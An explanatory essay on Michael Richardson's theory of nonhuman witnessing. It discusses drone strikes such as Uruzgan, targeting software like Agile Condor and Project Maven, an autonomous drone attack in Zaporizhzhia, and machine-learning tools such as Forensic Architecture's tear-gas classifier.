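# Michael Richardson on machines and algorithms as witnesses to violence

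## What Richardson means by nonhuman witnessing

Nonhuman witnessing is the idea, from media theory, that machines, landscapes and materials can witness events, especially acts of violence, without a person being present or in charge. Richardson (2024) develops it in *Nonhuman Witnessing* through drone warfare, machine learning, climate change and nuclear testing. He teaches at UNSW Sydney, and his staff page there, *Associate Professor Michael Richardson*, gives his field as media and lists him as co-director of two research groups, the Media Futures Hub and the Autonomous Media Lab. In his essay *The Testimony of Drones*, he recalls that drones kept coming up at the edges of his research for an earlier book on torture.

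### The strike in Uruzgan

The book opens with an American air strike in Afghanistan. At 6:15 on the morning of 21 February 2010, three vehicles stopped on an empty road in Uruzgan Province and their passengers got out to pray. An MQ-1 Predator drone overhead was filming them in infrared, which showed people and engines as white shapes on a grey-black background. The drone also carried Gilgamesh, a system that intercepts signals from nearby mobile phones. Its video travelled by satellite to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, by cable under the Atlantic to the crew's control station at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and on to military image analysts, called screeners, in Florida. Command posts also received the video, and a server farm stored it. Richardson thinks the footage probably later helped train the machine learning systems meant to replace such analysts. The drone was watching the convoy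 to protect a US Special Forces unit at nearby Khod, but the video never reached that unit because Afghanistan's communications network was too weak to carry it.

People on opposite sides of the planet argued over radio and text chat about what the white shapes were. According to Richardson, they settled on the military term "military-aged males", and a member of the drone crew interpreted the convoy's turn away from Khod as a flanking manoeuvre. A little after nine, two Kiowa helicopters fired Hellfire missiles into the first and third vehicles. The drone crew then switched to colour video, and women and eventually children became recognisable on the screen.

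The geographer Derek Gregory, whose research Richardson credits, reconstructed these hours from the US Army's investigation file. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* shows how the perceived threat developed message by message. At 5:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon. At 5:36 they reported at least one child, and two minutes later two children. The drone's sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot passed the sighting on as two "possible" children. When the passengers prayed, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Meanwhile, Afghan soldiers at Khod told the Americans that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

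Most critics know the strike only from the transcript of the crew's conversations, and they blame the crew. Gregory, in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, argues that the crew enthusiastically joined in an interpretation that others had already begun. In his reconstruction, the screeners saw children in the same feed the crew was watching, so the drone's blurred image made a deadly interpretation easy but not inevitable.

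Richardson reports that the Pentagon claimed sixteen dead, including three children, while villagers said twenty-three, including two boys named Daoud and Murtaza. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) later put the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured, and the Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead. Accounts of who died still differed. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the American investigators counted 23 men killed and listed a woman and three children among the injured, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child.

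Richardson asks who, or what, bore witness to all this. The survivors, the pilot, the analysts, the military lawyers and the journalists who came later all did, in different ways. He also points to the blackened road, the ground soaked in blood, the drone and its signal relays, the software that combed the phone data, and the cables and data centres behind it. He wants to count these things as participants in the witnessing, whereas most theories of witnessing would class them as evidence, or as go-betweens that need a human expert to interpret them.

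### Witnessing, testimony and evidence

Richardson's argument depends on distinguishing witnessing, testimony and evidence, although the words overlap in everyday speech. For Richardson, witnessing is a relation in which something registers an event in a way that calls for a response. Testimony is the account of the event that someone later gives to others, in a courtroom, a report or a poem. Evidence is an object, record or trace that a person interprets to support a claim about the event. Nasim, a mechanic who survived the Uruzgan strike, witnessed it as the missiles hit. He gave testimony when he later described the wrecked vehicles and the bodies. The photographs of those vehicles in the Army's file serve as evidence for anyone trying to establish what happened.

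Nonhuman witnessing widens the range of things that can take part in witnessing. Richardson defines it as the material and technical relations that produce ethical and political knowledge, along with responsibility, in ways that "can include but neither require nor privilege human actors". On this view, the Predator's pilot and infrared sensor belong to the same act of witnessing, and the sensor is more than the pilot's tool. The term does not imply praise, since a soldier can witness a massacre he is carrying out. Richardson calls a targeting algorithm in the same position a witness-perpetrator.

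It is hard to say where witnessing starts. A thermometer registers heat, but few people would call it a witness to a fire. Richardson raises this problem himself but declines to set criteria, because he thinks a checklist would obscure the differences between media and between settings. He says the cases that matter most are those that seem to address people and insist on a response from them. His position rests on a vitalism in the tradition of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, which holds that technical and material things register and communicate experience before anyone interprets them. Someone who rejects that premise can describe the whole Uruzgan strike as people witnessing, well or badly, through instruments, and nothing in the case rules that out.

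His other argument is practical and relies less on metaphysics. Courts, sciences and political movements already attach truth and responsibility to the word "witness". Richardson thinks that using this established word for machines and ecosystems can make relations with them ethical and political, whereas a new term might leave those relations merely informational. Extending the word has a real drawback, and he quotes Madiha Tahir's complaint that everything seems to be testifying these days except the people whose relatives the drone war has "blown to bits". Richardson agrees that hearing those people is vital. In UNSW's *To navigate the modern world, we need to redefine what it means* (2024), he adds that nobody needs to value human witnesses over nonhuman ones, or the reverse. This settles the matter of principle but doesn't address the scarcity of attention, which was Tahir's concern.

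### What he takes from Kelly Oliver

The idea that witnessing consists of address and response comes from the philosopher Kelly Oliver. In her theory, as Richardson presents it, a person becomes a subject, someone with a self and a standpoint, when others address them and they are able to respond. Oliver calls these capacities address-ability and response-ability. In her view, oppression does its deepest damage by destroying them, because a person whom nobody addresses, and whose answers nobody heeds, becomes less of a subject. Oliver puts witnessing first and treats trauma as what breaks it, whereas much writing on trauma starts with the wound and treats witnessing as a reaction to it. Her approach suits Richardson because it makes witnessing a general way of building relations, in wonder as well as in horror.

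Oliver's witness is always human, however, because she thinks witnessing requires language and gesture, which objects lack. Richardson keeps her structure of address and response but argues that it can also involve animals, machines and environments, provided that one stops modelling it on human conversation. A blackened road addresses a passer-by in the sense that it has registered an explosion and leaves the passer-by with something to reckon with.

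Response is harder to extend to nonhuman witnessing, because Oliver's subjects answer one another and the people on the road in Uruzgan could not answer the Predator. Gregory quotes one of the women, who remembered hearing a plane after the prayer but not being able to see it. Richardson concedes something similar in his chapter on ecology, where he observes that remote sensors bring the nonhuman world within people's reach but give them no way to address it in return.

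### Man the Witness

Richardson also argues that the restriction of witnessing to humans has a discreditable history. Courts in ancient Athens and Rome regarded the wounded body as the most reliable witness, and they tortured enslaved people to extract the truth. The Enlightenment brought new rules of proof and a new kind of witness, an individual who tells an ordered story and backs it with evidence. As this kind of witness became more important, objects lost standing. English law had long held a moving object that killed someone, known as a deodand, responsible for the death, but Britain abolished the rule in 1846.

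Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Richardson argues that the modern witness, who in theory could be anyone, was in practice the figure she calls Man, the Western bourgeois who passes himself off as humanity in general. Law in the slave-owning and settler colonies treated enslaved Africans and Indigenous people as less than full persons and denied them the right to attest to the violence they suffered. Women and people without property were often denied this right too. Science created its own version of the figure. Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, describes a gentleman observer, white and male by default, whose word could establish a fact because he seemed to add nothing of himself to it. Richardson calls the figure that law and science produced together "Man the Witness".

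This history makes a strong case that the category of witness has never been neutral, but it gives weaker support for extending that category from excluded people to machines and roads. Courts wronged enslaved people by silencing them when they were able to testify, and calling a sensor's output evidence rather than testimony does the sensor no comparable wrong. The deodand is a poor precedent because the old law treated the object as a culprit, without considering what it might have registered. Still, the history gives us reason to be suspicious of claims that only a certain kind of being can bear witness, since people have made such claims before about other people.

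### Weizman, Schuppli and Pugliese

Other scholars had already brought objects into the study of state violence, and Richardson defines his position by how it differs from theirs. One of them, Eyal Weizman, founded Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, that uses architectural techniques to investigate violence. Richardson describes one of its early cases, a 2012 drone strike on a house in Miranshah, Pakistan. The investigators started from phone footage smuggled out of the region, built a computer model of the house and plotted the shrapnel marks on its walls. They used the marks to estimate where in mid-air the missile had exploded. Stretches of wall without marks suggested where bodies had been.

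Weizman and his co-author Matthew Fuller accept that sensing is not confined to humans, but they write about how investigators assemble such traces into public knowledge. For Richardson, the witnessing relation does not depend on investigators. By his reasoning, the wall in Miranshah entered that relation when the shrapnel struck it, and would have done so even if no investigator had ever seen the footage.

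Susan Schuppli, an artist and theorist who has worked with Forensic Architecture, is closer to Richardson because she calls matter itself a witness. But she says matter becomes a "material witness" only when people unfold its history, put it into legible form and offer it for public debate, for example before a war crimes tribunal. Gregory reports that the Army's investigators watched the Predator's video from Uruzgan and that the military has never released it. The public file contains two screen captures, one of a missile hitting the lead vehicle and one of the moment after. The unreleased footage would not yet count as a witness under Schuppli's definition, but under Richardson's it could have been one since that morning in 2010, whether or not the Pentagon releases it.

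Joseph Pugliese proposes a "forensic ecology", which examines what remains of people, animals, plants and soil after military violence. He reports that after an attack on a village in Yemen, the remains of adults, children and animals were often impossible to tell apart. Richardson also looks beyond human victims, but he does not centre his work on law as Pugliese does, because he wants to follow harms that never become legally recognisable.

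Richardson's concept goes further than these three because it reaches violence that no forum has heard about, but it comes with no procedure for catching error comparable to an investigation, a public forum or a court. Those can establish that somebody misread a trace, as the Army's inquiry did for Uruzgan. Gregory recounts that the inquiry found the drone crew's reports had been inaccurate and had distorted the ground commander's decision.

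### Four concepts, and the ground at Maralinga

Drones and algorithms take up about half of the book. Richardson gives each of the book's four chapters a working concept. Violent mediation means sensing, sorting or transmitting the world in ways that are themselves harmful, as in weapons targeting. Machinic affect is the capacity of technical systems to affect, and be affected by, one another and people. Ecological trauma is the lasting injury that follows when violence breaks the relations that make up an ecosystem, its human members included. Radical absence describes how, in everyday digital media, something lost, such as a dead person or a destroyed sacred site, continues to affect people who come across its traces. Richardson does not claim that the four concepts form a single theory, and a given case need not involve them all.

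Richardson's discussion of ecological trauma is the part of his argument furthest from machines. Between 1953 and 1963 Britain tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in South Australia, which the authorities treated as empty. At Maralinga they exploded seven atomic bombs, and they scattered plutonium and blew it up in a series of so-called minor tests. The Yankunytjatjara elder Yami Lester told a royal commission in 1984 that a black, smoke-like cloud had rolled quietly through the trees after an explosion. Sore eyes, vomiting and skin rashes followed. Nyarri Morgan, a young man at the time, recalled that his people found dead kangaroos, took them for a gift from the gods, ate them and fell ill. Scientists at Monash University showed in 2021 that the soil still contained plutonium.

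The heat of the bombs also fused desert sand into a crust of glass. Yhonnie Scarce, a Kokatha and Nukunu artist whose peoples' country includes part of the test zone, works in blown glass. Her *Thunder Raining Poison* (2015) suspends a mass of glass yams in the shape of a nuclear explosion, turning a staple food into something inedible. Richardson counts the radioactive contamination and its decay as nonhuman witnesses, and he interprets Scarce's glass as a way for people to perceive what those witnesses register.

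Here his approach has a clear advantage over one that stops at human witnesses. Plutonium will go on registering the tests in soil and animals, as well as in human bodies, long after the last person who saw the cloud has died. Yet the call for a response reached the public through Lester's words, a university laboratory and an artist's studio. Without these, the isotopes would still have decayed, but nobody would have had anything to respond to. This makes Richardson's position closer to Schuppli's than he acknowledges, at least where witnessing is supposed to change what people do.

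## How drone sensors and targeting computers register violence

A drone's camera turns heat or light into numbers, software turns the numbers into a picture, and the crew turns part of the picture into a target. Each conversion leaves something out. Richardson calls this violent mediation and argues that the harm begins in the conversions, before anyone fires. His book also applies the term to mugshots, colonial land registers and pesticides. One of his military examples is the kill box, a temporary zone marked on a grid where commanders authorise deadly force in advance. Richardson argues that drawing the box is already violent because it changes the standing of everyone inside it.

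### From heat to target

An infrared camera's lens focuses heat radiation onto a grid of small detectors, one for each pixel. Each detector's reading becomes a number, which software displays as a shade of grey. Colour and most facial detail disappear at this first step, as they did over Uruzgan.

The camera also has a narrow field of view, which one operator compared to "looking through a soda straw". When crews zoom in on a vehicle, they lose sight of the village it came from and the traffic around it. Richardson adds that they tend to fixate on whatever stays inside the frame. Because the aircraft flies so high, crews see people from almost directly above.

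Transmission removes more detail. Equipment encodes and decodes the video several times on its way to the crew, and because bandwidth was limited, operators often received a poorer picture than the camera had recorded. The picture also arrives two to six seconds late, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 to 83 metres. Finally, software lays map coordinates and a time stamp over the video, and an operator fixes an aiming mark on a cluster of pixels.

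Richardson argues that blurred images made drone crews less hesitant, because they took poor information as a sign of threat. The Uruzgan mission supports this only in part, because the screeners did spot children. Richardson also says that the mission's atmosphere had turned everyone involved towards violence, which explains the crew's reading of the images better than the camera does. A rescue helicopter's infrared camera discards much the same detail without harming anyone. Richardson can accept this, because he reserves the term "violent mediation" for cases that serve a desire to control, dominate or kill. On that definition, however, the harm depends heavily on what the equipment is for, and less on how it converts what it senses into data.

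The camera fails most completely when the missile hits, because the explosion is hotter than the detectors can measure. They all return their maximum value, and the screen turns white. Smoke and hot debris then hide the wreckage. Operators usually search in infrared for moving survivors and bodies that are still warm. Richardson says they had to count all the dead as military-aged males until someone proved otherwise. Sometimes a second strike, known as a double tap, followed and was likely to hit people who had come to help.

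Richardson concedes that this kind of witnessing "carries no inherent ethics" and that justice enters only with testimony. The concession is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for him, since a white screen registers the explosion but it is hard to see what response it calls for. The drone differs from an ordinary recording device in that its recording helped to cause the event.

### More video than anyone could watch

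Military engineers tried to solve the soda-straw problem by widening the view. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported a camera system called ARGUS-IS, which combined 368 overlapping sensors of roughly five million pixels each into a single image of 1.8 billion pixels. From 20,000 feet it could film up to ten square miles at a resolution of six inches per pixel. The system was meant to let analysts open a video window on any part of the scene, follow a vehicle, or search the archive to see where it had come from. At that resolution a person seen from above fills perhaps half a dozen pixels, which is enough to follow someone through a city but not to recognise them.

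Richardson gives the system's output as up to a billion gigabytes a day. This looks far too high, because uncompressed colour video at its resolution and thirty frames a second would come to about 14 million gigabytes. Even at that lower figure, the drone would have had to send some 160 gigabytes every second through a patchwork of satellite, cable and wireless links. Watching all of it live would have taken hundreds or thousands of analysts. The system never delivered the total surveillance its promoters had promised, and engineers turned to computers that could sort the images on board and send only a selection to the ground.

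### Choosing targets from phone records

Drones also collect data that is never turned into images. Richardson divides American strikes in Afghanistan and the tribal areas of Pakistan into personality strikes, aimed at specific people the United States had identified as threats, and signature strikes, aimed at people whose behaviour or data fitted a pattern. For signature strikes, as he describes them, the drone's Gilgamesh equipment gathered phone metadata, such as which phone had connected to which mast and who had called or texted whom. A program called SKYNET then searched the metadata for "patterns of life", meaning habits of movement and contact that might indicate a threat. When someone's pattern crossed a threshold set in advance, that person could become a target, even if nobody knew their name or what they had said.

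Phone data is a weak basis for identifying a person, because people share handsets and swap SIM cards, and the same man can be an elder in one setting and a warlord in another. People who suspected they were being tracked through their phones passed them around and avoided gatherings. Richardson regards these habits as a collective form of witnessing, because people's daily lives had come to reflect a system that nobody could see. The habits must also have made the data worse, since a phone that changes hands joins two people's movements into one record. Whoever receives the resulting alert has no image of a face or vehicle to recheck.

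### Agile Condor

Agile Condor is a computer in a pod that hangs under the wing of a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, in place of one Hellfire missile. SRC, a non-profit defence company, developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its software examines video, infrared and radar images on board during the flight, classifies and ranks what it detects, and sends the ground only the imagery that passes a threshold of importance. Agile Condor cannot order a strike. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal describes its purpose as finding and tracking targets and proposing them to human commanders.

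Machine learning usually needs processors that use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat, which is a problem on an aircraft. The developers therefore experimented with neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells. The chips' artificial neurons activate only when they receive a signal, so the chips use little power while nothing is happening.

General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, flew the pod in North Dakota in 2020. An Army colonel at the Pentagon's AI centre told reporters that a year of classified testing would follow (Aviation Today, 2020). He said a Reaper carrying the pod could keep watching its targets after losing contact with the ground, instead of returning to base, and linked the pod to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video automatically. The next year SRC (2021) announced that in a flight test the pod had detected, tracked and classified "urban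 convoys" and had greatly reduced the data sent to the ground, but the company gave no error figures. The difficulty in Uruzgan was working out who was in the three vehicles, which everyone watching could already see formed a convoy.

The only accuracy figures come from papers that the developers published between 2015 and 2020. Several versions of the system recognised more than 90 percent of objects correctly. The test images included satellite pictures from the US Geological Survey and a public collection of radar images of military targets, made in 1995 at a much lower resolution than that of current sensors. Such tests measure how often the software correctly labels pictures whose contents the testers already know, but they cannot show how it performs over a crowded town or against people who are hiding.

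Software that identifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, ten of which carry fighters, and its software is right about 90 percent of each kind. It flags nine of the ten, along with 99 of the other 990, so eleven in every twelve alerts are false. These numbers are invented, and working out the real ones would require tests that the Air Force has classified. Richardson writes that outsiders also don't know, among other things, what data the system will be trained on, whether operators will see its confidence level, and whether it will keep learning in flight.

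With so little information available, Richardson turns to a promotional video that SRC released in 2016. A computer-generated Reaper drone flies over a dark city while green squares mark objects below. The drone's pod detects a man with a rocket launcher near a convoy and matches his face with 98 percent confidence. The convoy changes course and helicopters go to arrest him. The developers' technical papers never mention face recognition. Richardson treats the video as a guide to what the military wants from such systems, which is for threats to be identified with certainty and stopped without bloodshed. That is a fair use of an advertisement, though the video doesn't show how the pod works.

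### "Witnessing without evidence"

An analyst watching a full video feed sees a vehicle among others, near a market or a school, and may conclude that it is harmless. With the Agile Condor pod, the analyst starts with a vehicle that software has already marked as important, and most of what might have made it look ordinary stays on the aircraft. Richardson calls this "witnessing without evidence", because the suggestion to act comes without the context that would help people judge it. He also calls the pod a "machinic perpetrator". On his account, it is one of the witness-perpetrators because it is built to find enemies, so its witnessing is already biased towards violence.

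The phrase "without evidence" is too strong, because the pod transmits images that a person can look at and dispute. An investigator could check its selections afterwards only if it keeps the footage it doesn't send, and Richardson does not establish whether it does. His argument is stronger for the images that never reach anyone. If software with no category for children had filtered the Uruzgan footage, the children's presence would not have caused it to forward the frames in which the screeners saw them.

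The word "perpetrator" fits an armed system in combat better than it fits the Agile Condor pod as it stands, which CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, describes as an airborne testbed for hardware and software. Since the book appeared, SRC (2024) has announced a further $12.4 million for a version intended for several kinds of vehicle, with a live flight demonstration and a completion date of October 2026. In 2020 the colonel's own project, Smart Sensor, was helping to develop the pod. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) put that company's share of the project at $94.8 million, with work due to end in March 2026.

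In January 2026 SRC won another $24 million from the Air Force laboratory for on-board AI, according to ASDNews' *SRC Awarded $24M AF Contract to Develop Next-Gen Embedded Computing Capabilities* (2026). The announcement does not name Agile Condor, but it describes the same kind of work, along with ways to train models on very little data and retrain them quickly as conditions change. Quick retraining would make published accuracy figures even less useful, because the model in the air might not be the one anyone had tested. None of these announcements mentions use in combat. *First Look At General Atomics' Wildfire, Its Successor To The MQ-9 Reaper* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Air Force is looking for cheaper armed drones after heavy Reaper losses, so the pod may outlast the aircraft that first carried it.

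### Mapping the damage in Aleppo

Richardson contrasts the drone war with a project that used remote sensing on behalf of people under bombardment. He reports that the battle for the Syrian city of Aleppo, from 2012 to 2016, killed 31,273 civilians. The Center for Spatial Research, a Columbia University group led by the architect Laura Kurgan, put an interactive map of the destruction online in January 2016, according to its *Conflict Urbanism*. Other organisations were already mapping the damage by eye from expensive, detailed satellite images, but only occasionally. The United Nations' satellite programme had published two damage maps in five years, based on five images.

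Kurgan's group wanted a continuous record. The Center for Spatial Research's *Remote Sensing Urban Damage* sets out the group's method, which relies on free images from two American Landsat satellites designed to monitor forests and farmland. Each satellite photographed Aleppo every 16 days. In the black-and-white images, each pixel covers a square 15 metres across and has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A paved road might measure 62, a concrete roof 94 and a group of trees 24.

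The researchers removed pixels obscured by clouds or their shadows, then compared each image with one taken 16 days later. Damaged buildings often became darker, while areas that had lost trees became brighter because the ground was paler. Haze, the angle of the sun and ordinary building work also change brightness, so the researchers ignored any change below a set threshold. On Castello Road, a supply route into the rebel-held east, the method detected large changes between 25 May and 10 June 2016. A detailed satellite image from 11 June showed a badly damaged overpass, and a video filmed from a passing car confirmed the damage.

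Each pixel in the group's images covers 225 square metres, enough for a whole house, so a hole in a wall is unlikely to register. Clouds hide what happens beneath them, and a construction site can look like bomb damage. The images cannot show who dropped a bomb or who died. The group calls the method "rife with ambiguity and flaws", and one confirmed road is not enough to show how often it is wrong. The more recent *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) deals with some of these problems. It maps damage in Gaza and Ukraine with free satellite radar, which works through cloud, and applies a statistical test to each pixel to separate real change from normal variation.

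For decades the US government limited commercial satellite images to half a metre per pixel, too coarse to make out human bodies. But even sharper images would not show all violence. Richardson cites the theorist Ariella Azoulay's argument that photographs of Berlin in 1945 show ruined buildings but not the mass rape that took place among them. He finds a similar gap in local activists' drone videos of Aleppo's empty streets, which do not show the dead and displaced. The Columbia map includes such drone videos and videos filmed on the ground.

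In NASA's *Laura Kurgan*, a profile of her work, Kurgan said she hoped her group's software would help by "directing human eyes to the right places" on detailed images. Agile Condor's makers could describe their product in almost the same words. The important differences lie outside the software. Anyone who doubts the Aleppo map can download the images and repeat the comparison, and a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. With a Reaper, the images are secret and a false alarm may lead to a missile strike. Richardson weakens this contrast by finding violent mediation in the Aleppo map too, because its low resolution obscures detail. If low resolution is enough to count as violent mediation, the term no longer distinguishes a map of bomb damage from a system for choosing bombing targets.

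### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

When Richardson wrote, autonomous weapons already existed in limited forms, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming fire under preset rules. He expected machine learning to take them much further. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone responsible had selected its final target without an operator.

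Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from that investigation. The drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

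Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it navigated by stored pictures of the terrain. As it approached, its software searched the camera image for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone missed its selected target and exploded nearby. On this account, no person picked the exact point of attack and the software did not pick the people who died, but somebody had sent an explosive to a petrol station, where there were likely to be people.

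*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Autonomous drones had already killed people in the war. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that two years before its publication, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The journal, citing New Scientist, reports that they killed two Russian soldiers.

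The drone at Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, unlike the Predator over Uruzgan, so nobody watched through its camera, and the explosion destroyed any image it still held. The drone is closer to Richardson's witness-perpetrator than Agile Condor is, because the same machine registered the target, selected it and attacked.

Yet the drone did leave evidence. Ukrainian officials said its computer was not encrypted, so experts could recover the terrain pictures and examine the code, which showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Other drones from the attack had failed to explode, and reporters photographed the Nvidia computers inside two of them. The evidence is limited, because Ukrainian officials and experts supplied much of it and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the Russians had encrypted the computer, investigators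 would still have known about the missing antenna and the radio silence, which suggest that nobody was steering but don't show what the software had been trained to find.

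## When a machine learning system counts as a witness

Engineers train software like the Molniya drone's on examples rather than giving it a written description of a propane tank, and the choice of examples largely determines what it can detect. In *Witnessing Algorithms*, the second chapter of his book, Richardson argues that software trained this way can itself be a witness. In what he calls algorithmic witnessing, the software picks out an event as significant and as calling for action.

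### How a classifier learns

Training an image classifier starts with pictures that people have labelled, for instance as "truck" or "no truck". Each picture is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. The usual kind of classifier, a convolutional neural network, slides small grids of numbers called filters across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. One filter may produce a high total where light meets dark along a vertical line, and another at corners. The next layer of filters works on these totals, so later layers respond to larger patterns, such as wheels. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for each label.

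At first the scores are mostly wrong. A training program measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If a picture shows a truck and the network scores "truck" at 0.2, the error is about 1.6. At a score of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. The program calculates how a small change to each number in the filters would affect the error, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of rounds of this, the network also scores new pictures well, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on.

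Developers test a network on labelled pictures they have kept back from training, so the test doesn't reveal mistakes in the labelling scheme itself. Engineers call the labelled set "ground truth". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), draws on the sociologist Florian Jaton's argument that an algorithm reproduces its ground truth wherever people use it.

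### Machinic affect and platform seeing

Richardson describes this process as machinic affect. The pictures change the numbers in the filters, the numbers in one layer change what the next layer produces, and the final score may change what a drone crew does. He stresses that training creates these relations without anyone choosing them individually. He also says that nobody can visualise what happens inside the layers. This is too strong, because engineers can print every number and often show which part of a picture raised a score. But they usually cannot turn millions of numbers into a reason that someone could dispute. Richardson acknowledges in a note that research on explaining such systems is growing.

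Machinic affect is a fair description of a neural network, but it also describes a thermostat, whose parts affect one another and the people in the room, so machinic affect alone is not enough to show that a system is a witness.

Richardson also relies on MacKenzie and Munster's *Platform Seeing* (2019). They argue that seeing on digital platforms is spread across phones, data centres, neural networks and people, and that no single observer could take it all in. A photograph on Facebook is both something for friends to look at and material for training the company's image recognition. They call this perception "invisual" because it depends on how the numbers in one picture compare with those in others, regardless of what the picture might mean to a viewer.

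Richardson makes a parallel argument that witnessing can happen across a system with no single witness in it. His example is drone video of a strike that killed a dozen people in a wedding procession in Yemen in December 2013. He writes that the video has no meaning to a classifier beyond its similarity to other footage. He accepts that such witnessing is "stunted and strange", and that software fails to register any violence its labels leave out.

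In the Uruzgan strike, people did most of the seeing, and that work was already spread across continents. But a screener in Florida could recognise a child and tell the crew. Platform seeing gives a good reason not to look for a single observer, though it leaves open whether the whole system witnesses or only the people in it do.

### Training a computer to find tear gas

In November 2018 American border agents fired tear gas at civilians. Many of the grenades came from Safariland, a company owned by Warren Kanders, who was vice chair of the board of the Whitney Museum in New York. The museum invited Forensic Architecture to its 2019 Biennial, and the group responded by making a film about Kanders's companies with the film-maker Laura Poitras. According to her company, Praxis Films, the museum had no influence on the work.

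For the same project, called Triple Chaser after one of Safariland's grenades, the group trained a classifier to find the grenade in online pictures. Kermode, Akturk and colleagues (2020) explain in *Objects of violence* that this was useful because sales of tear gas, unlike most American exports of military equipment, are not on public record. Outsiders find out who has bought the gas only when pictures of the canisters appear online.

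Forensic Architecture's *Computer Vision in Triple Chaser* (2018) reports that the group found fewer than a hundred pictures of the canister and needed about a thousand. It filled the gap with computer-generated images, known as synthetic training data. Activists with spent canisters filmed them from every side, and the group used the clips to build a three-dimensional model. The group's designers varied the model's markings, dirt, scratches and dents, along with the lighting and camera position, and a video game engine turned the results into thousands of pictures. Because the engine records which pixels belong to the canister, nobody had to label them by hand.

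Kermode and colleagues trained their networks on 700 detailed synthetic images and 20,000 simpler ones, mixed with ordinary photographs of other things. A network trained this way could learn to tell renderings from photographs instead of canisters from other objects, so they added a component that predicted each picture's source and adjusted the main network to make those predictions fail.

Richardson writes that the system identified canisters "with a high degree of accuracy". The group is more cautious in its own publications and gives no single accuracy figure. *Objects of Violence* (2019), a poster about the work, reports a test set of about 130 real pictures. The researchers measured performance by the area under a curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random picture with a canister higher than a random picture without one. Synthetic images raised this figure and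 made training faster.

Later work had mixed results. In Forensic Architecture's *Detecting Tear Gas* (2020), a classifier for a more common type of canister also responded to rubbish bins. The group's follow-up, *Detecting Tear Gas Canisters With Limited Training Data* (2022), found that several techniques could improve detection, including adding synthetic images to the training set.

Even a mediocre classifier can save a lot of work, because the group uses it only to decide what to look at first. Its search tool, Mtriage, takes one frame from every second of a video, scores it and ranks the results. Researchers start at the top and stop when the suggestions are no longer useful. A trained researcher took a week to find 173 images of the grenade, while Mtriage scanned the same sources in a couple of hours.

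The group also tried the tool on footage of the 2014 battle of Ilovaisk in Ukraine. An expert had already spent three weeks collecting 37 relevant videos. Mtriage processed about 600 videos in four hours, and in less than twenty minutes the expert found two important ones he had missed. This is good evidence for the search method, but it isn't evidence for synthetic data, because the tank classifier was trained on ordinary photographs.

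In July 2019 eight artists, including Forensic Architecture, withdrew from the Biennial. Kanders resigned from the museum's board, and Safariland later announced that it would sell its tear gas division. Little of this was due to the classifier. Photographers had already identified the grenades at the border, and 95 museum staff members had protested before the exhibition opened, as Poitras recalls in Forensic Architecture's *Triple-Chaser* (2019), the press release for the film.

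Richardson argues that the classifier does the witnessing that turns traces of events into evidence. Kermode and colleagues give it a smaller role, writing that human experts must verify its output because the discoveries can have legal consequences. Helping people find evidence doesn't seem enough to make the classifier a witness, since nobody calls an index a witness for leading a historian to the right page in a box of letters.

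His argument is stronger for archives too large for anyone to watch. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a similar project in which the group VFRAME made 10,000 synthetic images of a cluster munition and its blast sites. Researchers used them to search 350,000 hours of video from the war in Syria. Watching it all would take one person forty years without sleep. People still checked what the software found, but probably no one will ever watch most of the footage it didn't flag.

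### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon also had more drone video than its analysts could watch, and Richardson cites officials who said that 99 percent of it went unreviewed. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven with a memo, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work asked for software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, first for the campaign against Islamic State.

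The project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, said the software would start with 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first product reached the Middle East that December and analysed video from small ScanEagle drones.

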